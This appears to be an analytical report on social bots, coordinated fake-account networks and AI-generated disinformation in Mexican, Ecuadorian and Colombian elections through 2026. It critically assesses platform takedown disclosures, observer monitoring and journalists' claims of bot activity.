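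On 2 December 2021, Twitter disclosed a Mexican network of 276 accounts that it had suspended. The accounts had shared posts supporting political parties and the government's public health measures. In *Seeing Double*, Cryst, Gallagher and Thiel (2021) found coordinated posting and praise for López Obrador. Many of the accounts also promoted companies in Grupo Salinas, a conglomerate owned by López Obrador's ally Ricardo Salinas Pliego, and defended its decision to keep stores open during the pandemic lockdown. Some accounts harassed opponents of the two men. It is unknown whether anyone at the conglomerate ordered this.

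The network produced only 19,277 posts, with a median of 31 per account, a volume that people could have posted by hand. Each post drew an average of two reactions. Most of the activity took place in 2019 and 2020, and Cryst and colleagues found no clear connection to the 2021 races.

Better evidence of bots in those elections came from a different dataset, which Twitter had labelled as Venezuelan. Its 277 accounts posted 860,060 times, or about 3,100 times per account, compared with about 70 per account in the Mexican network. Twitter described it as a spam operation supporting Venezuela's government. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* concluded that it was four or five separate groups with little in common, and that some of the accounts posted automatically. Some accounts gave their location as Mexico or Colombia.

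The Mexican accounts in that dataset promoted commercial brands and political hashtags, and in 2021 accounts in the dataset amplified posts by candidates for governor. This mixture looks like work for hire, as with the accounts that promoted several parties in 2018. A researcher who looked only at the dataset labelled "Mexico" would have missed these accounts. Twitter's country label reflected its judgment of the operation as a whole, and in this case it poorly described what some of the accounts did.

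### What Meta and X disclose in 2026

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, still reports the networks it removes, but less often. Its reports were monthly in 2021, then quarterly, and now come out twice a year. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, still gives the number of accounts and followers and the amount spent on advertising for most networks, and includes technical details that other investigators can use to look for related accounts.

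Every influence network in the August report used generative AI, if only for profile pictures. One commercial operation in Israel connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote comments relevant to the posts they were promoting. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts belonging to that operation. The automated accounts fit the definition of social bots far better than Estraterra's pages do.

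None of the influence networks in the report targeted Ecuador, Colombia or Mexico. Meta did remove more than 1,000 accounts and other assets in Colombia under its rules on dangerous organisations. These belonged to what Meta called a far-left terrorist organisation, so their removal is not evidence of election bots.

The last removal that the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* lists for any of the three countries is from December 2021. It involved Wish Win, a Mexican public relations firm whose network worked in Mexico, Ecuador and three other countries and spent about $285,000 on advertisements. The database runs to the end of 2025 and has no entry that names Colombia, but it is incomplete. Several entries for March 2021 don't name a country, and it omits a network of 390 accounts in Spain and Argentina that, according to Primicias, Facebook removed during Ecuador's 2021 election.

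The gap since 2021 covers Mexico's 2024 presidential election and Ecuador's in 2025. The database lists 45 removals for 2021, nine of them originating in Mexico, but 20 worldwide for 2024. Meta may have found fewer networks, looked less closely at Latin America or published fewer cases, so the gap does not show that parties and agencies stopped using fake accounts.

X has disclosed far less. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks aimed at the American midterm elections. Access to these 705,864 posts allowed researchers to establish that about 84 percent had received no likes, according to DiResta.

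In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the announcement. DiResta calls this the company's first public removal in years and points out that X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had done or how many people they had reached. A researcher at Clemson University had to reconstruct some of the activity independently. Most of the accounts he found had no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

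The announcement did not concern Latin America. That same month, the Mexican government published a count of bots and trolls. Only X has the login records that could be used to check that count.

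## Monitoring by newsrooms and election observers, 2018 to 2026

Journalists and election observers don't have access to login records and must work from public posts. This is a particular problem in Colombia, because people run most of the accounts in the organised groups known as *bodegas*.

### What a bodega looks like from outside

A coordinator might send 40 people a hashtag, a few ready-made sentences and a starting time, and each person might post from three accounts. An analyst would then see 120 accounts that publish the same texts within minutes of one another, repost the same politicians and rarely talk to anyone. A botnet of 120 accounts with random delays would look much the same. The two are even harder to tell apart when participants schedule their posts in a dashboard.

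Public posts don't show payments either. An employee, a contractor who charges by the hashtag and an unpaid party member may all follow the same instruction at the same time. Colombian politicians also use "bodega" as an insult for the other side's supporters, so the word alone isn't proof that anyone was paid. To find out, a reporter needs internal evidence, such as the messages with the instructions or an invoice. Even an invoice can be vague, like the one for "social media" work that Óscar Iván Zuluaga's campaign paid in 2014.

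In 2026, a sensible reply to an unexpected question is a poor sign that a person runs an account, because a language model can write the reply. It was a fairly good sign in the 2010s, when bots could not hold a conversation.

### Ninety-five accounts behind three hashtags

Iván Duque won Colombia's presidency in 2018 as the candidate of Álvaro Uribe's party, the Centro Democrático. DFRLab's *Bot-Like Accounts and Pro-Government Hashtags in Colombia* examined three hashtags that supported the party at awkward moments between May and July 2019. No national election was taking place then, but local elections followed in October.

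On 1 May, #SíALasObjeciones ("yes to the objections") supported the president's objections to a law on the special court set up under the peace agreement. Later that month, The New York Times reported that the head of the army had ordered troops to double the number of criminals and militants they killed, captured or forced to surrender. Critics responded with a hashtag about civilians killed by soldiers in the 2000s, and the party's side responded with #ApoyoAMilitaresYFuerzaPublica ("support for soldiers and the security forces"). On 12 July, #AriasEstamosContigo ("Arias, we are with you") expressed support for Andrés Felipe Arias, a former agriculture minister whom the United States had just extradited to serve a 17-year sentence in a corruption case.

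The Arias hashtag first appeared at 8:26 a.m. and was trending by 9:50, after 1,130 posts. About 88 percent of these were reposts, and they came from 407 accounts. DFRLab found that 370 of the 407 had only reposted other people, and that 95 of those 370 had also taken part in the two earlier campaigns. Together, the 95 accounts posted an average of 1,171 times per hashtag, or about 12 times each, and 96.2 percent of their posts were reposts.

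The high share of reposts was to be expected, because DFRLab had picked the 95 from accounts that did nothing but repost at the start of the Arias campaign. Open supporters also mostly reposted: on 12 July, 872 users who described themselves as *uribistas*, followers of Uribe, posted the hashtag 4,468 times, and 91.6 percent of their posts were reposts. The 95 were more than twice as active as these users, who averaged about five posts each, but a party's keenest supporters are also the people most likely to take part in three of its campaigns in ten weeks.

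DFRLab then ran the 95 accounts through Botometer, which gave only 11 a more than 50 percent probability of being bots. Because Botometer often misclassifies people as bots, especially in languages other than English, the analysts did not treat its scores as conclusive and compared them with their own warning signs, mainly how much an account posted, how anonymous it was and how much of its activity only amplified others.

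Their main example, @SanchezH2010, scored 4.1 out of 5 for resemblance to a bot, but Botometer put the probability that it was fully automated at only 50 percent. The account averaged 138.8 posts a day. DFRLab considers 72 a day suspicious and more than 144 highly suspicious. Reposts made up 99.5 percent of its output, its avatar showed no identifiable person, and its background was a press photograph of Uribe with a former vice-minister. Six more of the 11 accounts published only reposts and revealed little about their owners. Two of those six used a picture of Uribe and averaged 126 and 175 posts a day.

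The cross-check improves on a Botometer score alone, but the two methods are not independent, because Botometer also uses an account's profile and activity. An anonymous account that reposts all day will look automated by both methods. The photographs, which DFRLab calls stolen, are also weak evidence, because a supporter who uses a press picture of Uribe on a profile isn't pretending to be him.

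Even if all 11 accounts were bots, they probably contributed little to the Arias hashtag, which drew 25,753 posts that day. At the group's average of 12 posts each, they would have added about 130. If they were ten times as active as the rest of the group, their share would still be only about 5 percent.

The party's own role in the campaign is much better documented. Twenty-seven verified accounts of its officials posted the Arias hashtag, as did 126 accounts whose owners described themselves as party members. DFRLab concluded only that some of the users who amplified the party showed signs of automation. The study does not cover the 2018 presidential race or the 2022 race, which Gustavo Petro won.

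### Ecuador since 2021

Ecuadorians elected a president in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and on 16 November 2025 they rejected all four proposals in a referendum called by President Daniel Noboa. The platform evidence for the 2021 race is Facebook's removal of 390 accounts in Spain and Argentina. The removal doesn't show whether software ran the accounts or how many Ecuadorians saw their posts.

The removal also does not show whether such operations became more common. Noboa did not run for president until 2023, and by 2025 generative AI had made false images and voices much cheaper to produce. Claims about bots or AI-generated content in those later campaigns, including the referendum, need separate evidence.

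### Observing Colombia's 2026 presidential campaign

In the runoff of 21 June 2026, Abelardo de la Espriella, a conservative outsider, faced Iván Cepeda, whom President Petro wanted as his successor. The preliminary count gave De la Espriella 49.66 percent and Cepeda 48.70 percent, with a record turnout of 63.6 percent, according to MOE UE's *Declaración preliminar* (2026), the European Union observers' first statement on the runoff. The observers described a very polarised, mainly online campaign.

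MOE, the Colombian observer network that had followed the 2016 referendum, monitored the online debate with eMonitor+, which it ran with the United Nations Development Programme and FLIP, a Colombian press freedom foundation. The software collects posts from X and Facebook that match search terms, including replies to the candidates' official accounts, and reviewers then read a selection of them. For MOE's *Monitoreo de la conversación digital en Colombia* (2026), it collected 27,305 posts between 11 and 16 June, and reviewers read 653.

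The best-known result is that 95.3 percent of the posts analysed were "toxic communication". The search was designed to find possible attacks on candidates, journalists and electoral authorities, and MOE then chose 653 posts as likely examples of toxic or hateful speech. Reviewers classed 622 as toxic and the other 31 as offensive or hate speech, so they found none of the posts harmless. Because the sample was not random, as MOE notes, the 95.3 percent cannot be used to estimate how much of what Colombians wrote about the election was toxic.

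The monitoring was not designed to count bots, and it puts an insult posted by software in the same category as the same insult typed by a voter. MOE concluded that candidates, campaigns and other prominent figures set the tone, and that ordinary users repeated and sharpened their attacks. It based this on an AI-assisted reading of all the posts collected. Such a reading can find the same phrases in a candidate's speech and in users' replies, but it can't easily rule out that both took them from somewhere else. Still, the finding is a useful reminder that a message can spread widely without a botnet if a presidential candidate posts it.

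The European Union's election observation mission (MOE UE) examined 1,706 posts by government bodies from the first half of June and found that 47 percent praised the government's record, up from 36 percent before the first round. Many used shared hashtags such as #100LogrosDePetro ("100 achievements of Petro"). The observers considered this a breach of Colombian law on the use of public resources.

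Advertising was another way to reach voters without bots. De la Espriella's campaign advertised heavily on YouTube and TikTok, which, unlike Meta, do not publish detailed figures on political spending. Both candidates also used content creators to spread their messages. MOE's *Informe para la Décimo Quinta Comisión Nacional de Coordinación y Seguimiento* (2026) reports that third parties and digital communication firms bought advertisements during the first round, and that MOE could not always establish how the buyers were connected to the campaigns they helped. Hidden sponsors of this kind resemble the Estraterra and CLS networks on Facebook more than they resemble a botnet.

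### What the observers found about AI-generated content

The observers agreed that campaigns and their supporters used generative AI. The European mission described the use of AI and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person) in the runoff as "unprecedented". MOE UE's *Declaración preliminar* (2026), the mission's 2 June statement on the first round, reports that false images, recordings and videos made with AI often carried the campaign's main false stories. These stories targeted candidates on different sides, linking Cepeda to illegal armed groups, portraying De la Espriella as unreliable and presenting a third candidate, Paloma Valencia, as taking orders from Uribe.

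The same statement describes candidates using AI to produce large amounts of advertising, at a speed and cost that the mission thought impossible two months earlier. The comparison seems exaggerated, since cheap image and video generators were available well before the spring of 2026. The campaigns may have learned to use them between the congressional elections in March and the presidential vote in May. Most of this material was presumably ordinary advertising, and an AI-made poster of a candidate did not necessarily deceive the voters who saw it.

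For election day, MOE's *Segunda vuelta de las elecciones a Presidencia de la República 2026* (2026) drew on 20,001 posts from X and Facebook. MOE concluded that content generated or manipulated with AI had helped to deepen polarisation on a day when voters already had too much information to check. The report gives no number or share of AI-generated posts and doesn't compare people who saw them with people who did not, so the conclusion is plausible but rests on expert judgment. Hostility also rose as the count revealed how close the result was, and a one-point margin can anger people even without AI content.

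MOE also kept a separate record of false stories with Madrid's Complutense University, using claims that three fact-checking teams had already examined. Just over half of these stories attacked candidates, and 18 percent encouraged distrust of the electoral process. Nearly 30 percent appealed to a false authority, such as a fake official statement or an invented quotation from a public figure. AI makes such forgeries easier, but they can be made without it. The record depends on what the fact-checkers chose to check, so a striking deepfake is more likely to appear in it than a dull rumour on WhatsApp.

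The Organization of American States also sent a mission, and MOE/OEA's *Tercer Informe* (2026) states that "in some cases" people used AI tools to disinform and to spread violent images. It cites MOE's report of 10 June for this, so the two missions' agreement on this point should not count as independent confirmation. In the June report, MOE expresses concern about manipulated content made with AI but gives no figures.

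Press coverage made the evidence sound more precise than it was. Semana's *La inteligencia artificial se metió en la campaña presidencial* (2026) reported that a study had for the first time identified AI as a relevant factor in a Colombian presidential campaign. The magazine quoted the figures of 27,305 posts and 95.3 percent, which measure hostility, not how many posts AI produced.

In May 2026, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on elections, published the policy paper *Desinformación electoral en Colombia*. The paper listed AI among the emerging risks but argued, from experience in other countries, that such threats become real mainly when political and social actors exploit them. The Colombian campaign fits that argument reasonably well, since many of the false stories repeated accusations that rival camps were already making.

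In all these findings, someone used a model to produce a picture, a voice, a video or an advertisement. None of them shows a language model running an account by choosing whom to answer, writing the reply and posting it without a person's approval. The commercial operation in Israel that Meta reported in August 2026 shows that the technology allowed this.

Outsiders would find it hard to recognise accounts run by language models. A fluent reply doesn't show that an account is automated, because a person can copy one from a chatbot. Better signs would be dozens of accounts that each answer strangers within seconds for hours at a time, or that post a model's refusal message by mistake.

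### Petro's claim about bot farms and millions of voters

In September 2026 Petro, who had left office the month before, told members of the European Parliament in Strasbourg that AI and bot farms had served to "falsify reality" and dull the minds of millions of Colombians. El Pilón's *Petro dice que la inteligencia artificial “embruteció” a millones de colombianos* (2026) reported that he blamed a small group with great economic and technological power, and that the speech was part of his campaign to show the election had been fraudulent.

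The observers did find false AI-generated content, some of it aimed at Cepeda, but the European mission also found false stories about De la Espriella. Neither the mission's preliminary statements nor MOE's monitoring reports included a count of bot farms. A deepfake can spread without a bot farm, because a candidate's supporters can send it to their relatives.

The number of deceived voters is the hardest part of Petro's claim to believe. De la Espriella led by nearly 251,000 votes, the Associated Press (2026) reported two days after the runoff, so Cepeda would have won if about 126,000 of De la Espriella's voters had chosen him instead. Petro claimed that millions were deceived. Even two million would be about 15 percent of the roughly 13 million votes De la Espriella received. The persuasion experiments with AI models don't make that figure more believable, since they tested conversations,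 not false videos seen in passing.

A much smaller effect could have decided the election, and no one can rule that out from the published monitoring. To make a case that it did, Petro would have to show which accounts spread the material, how many undecided voters saw it, and that more of them moved towards De la Espriella than towards Cepeda.

The best-known replies to Petro answered an earlier accusation about the software used in the count, which he questioned before and after the runoff. Esteban González Pons, who led the European mission, said that his observers had seen no irregularities in the counting. In Associated Press' *EU observers back Colombia vote count amid challenge to results* (2026), he also expressed surprise that the president was denouncing irregularities "that the candidates haven't denounced". The software could not easily have changed the outcome because, according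 to the mission's statement, judges and notaries establish the official result from the original tally sheets, with the candidates' lawyers present.

This is strong evidence against the charge that someone altered the votes, but not against the charge that someone misled the voters, which observers at a polling station can't see. Petro combined the two charges in his speech in Strasbourg, but a campaign can mislead voters even if the ballots are counted correctly.

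### Five and a half hours of posts about the new president

De la Espriella took office on 7 August. A judge later ordered him to apologise for violating religious neutrality at his inauguration. He did so in a televised address on 30 August, then ended the address by raising his right hand and declaring "Viva Cristo Rey" ("long live Christ the King"). The slogan is also associated with supporters of the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco.

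The next day the investigative news site Cuestión Pública used X's paid API to download posts mentioning the president's account. Its *La maquinaria digital que blinda el poder* (2026) reports 5,001 posts from 3,626 accounts between 9:07 a.m. and 2:39 p.m. Posts with the slogan had a median of 11 views, and 89 percent were never reposted. The journalists concluded that this was an "occupation" rather than a conversation. In their view, a swarm of accounts was simulating agreement and drowning out criticism, mainly targeting women in the opposition.

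The volume of posts doesn't support this. The accounts averaged about 1.4 posts each, well within the range DFRLab considered normal in Mexico. There were only 1,375 more posts than accounts, so at most 1,375 accounts can have posted more than once. At least 2,251 accounts, or 62 percent, mentioned the president only once. A large botnet could produce this pattern by posting once from each account, as the Turkish ones did, but so could several thousand people who had watched the address the night before.

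Even the total may be a poor measure of how much people were posting. Cuestión Pública had planned to cover the hours from nine to three, but its download ended at 2:39 with 5,001 posts, which looks very much as if it had reached a limit of 5,000. The search also returned posts from anyone who mentioned the president's account, including critics who tagged him to complain.

The low number of views fits Cuestión Pública's reading, but it fits ordinary use of X equally well, since most replies to a famous person get very little attention. The journalists would need the median for mentions of another politician over the same hours to know whether 11 views is unusual. It is also hard to see how posts with so few views could drown out criticism, unless many of them appear under widely read posts, where a reader might see a long row of approving replies without looking closely at any of them.

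Cuestión Pública's more direct evidence of coordination comes from comparing posts that used the slogan with posts that attacked women. The journalists counted both in 15-minute intervals and found a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of 0.53 is 0.28, so about 28 percent of the variation in one count is associated with variation in the other.

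Much of that correlation could arise without coordination, because the number of posts on almost every subject rises when more people are on X. The first and last intervals were also incomplete, with only eight or nine minutes of data each, which would lower both counts and raise the correlation. And if the journalists counted posts containing both the slogan and an insult in both sets, the two lines would partly reflect the same posts.

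Fifteen minutes is also a very long interval for this purpose, because thousands of strangers will be active in that time. The download contains the exact time of every post, so Cuestión Pública could look for repeated matches within seconds, at least among accounts that posted several times, as DeBot did.

The journalists also found that 58 percent of the accounts that used the slogan had taken part in the attacks. This is a reason for concern about how the president's supporters treat women, whoever runs the accounts. But it is weak evidence of central direction without a comparison with supporters who did not use the slogan. People who support the same cause often have the same opponents, and the slogan may have appealed to the most combative supporters.

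The most suspicious detail is that one in five of the accounts had published more than 50,000 posts. For an account opened ten years ago, that is about 14 posts a day, which a person with strong opinions can easily manage, but for one opened two years ago it is 68 a day, close to the rate that DFRLab treats as suspicious. The accounts' creation dates would therefore help to separate long-standing enthusiasts from newer accounts that deserve a closer look, but would not show whether those newer accounts were run by bots or by the paid staff of a bodega.
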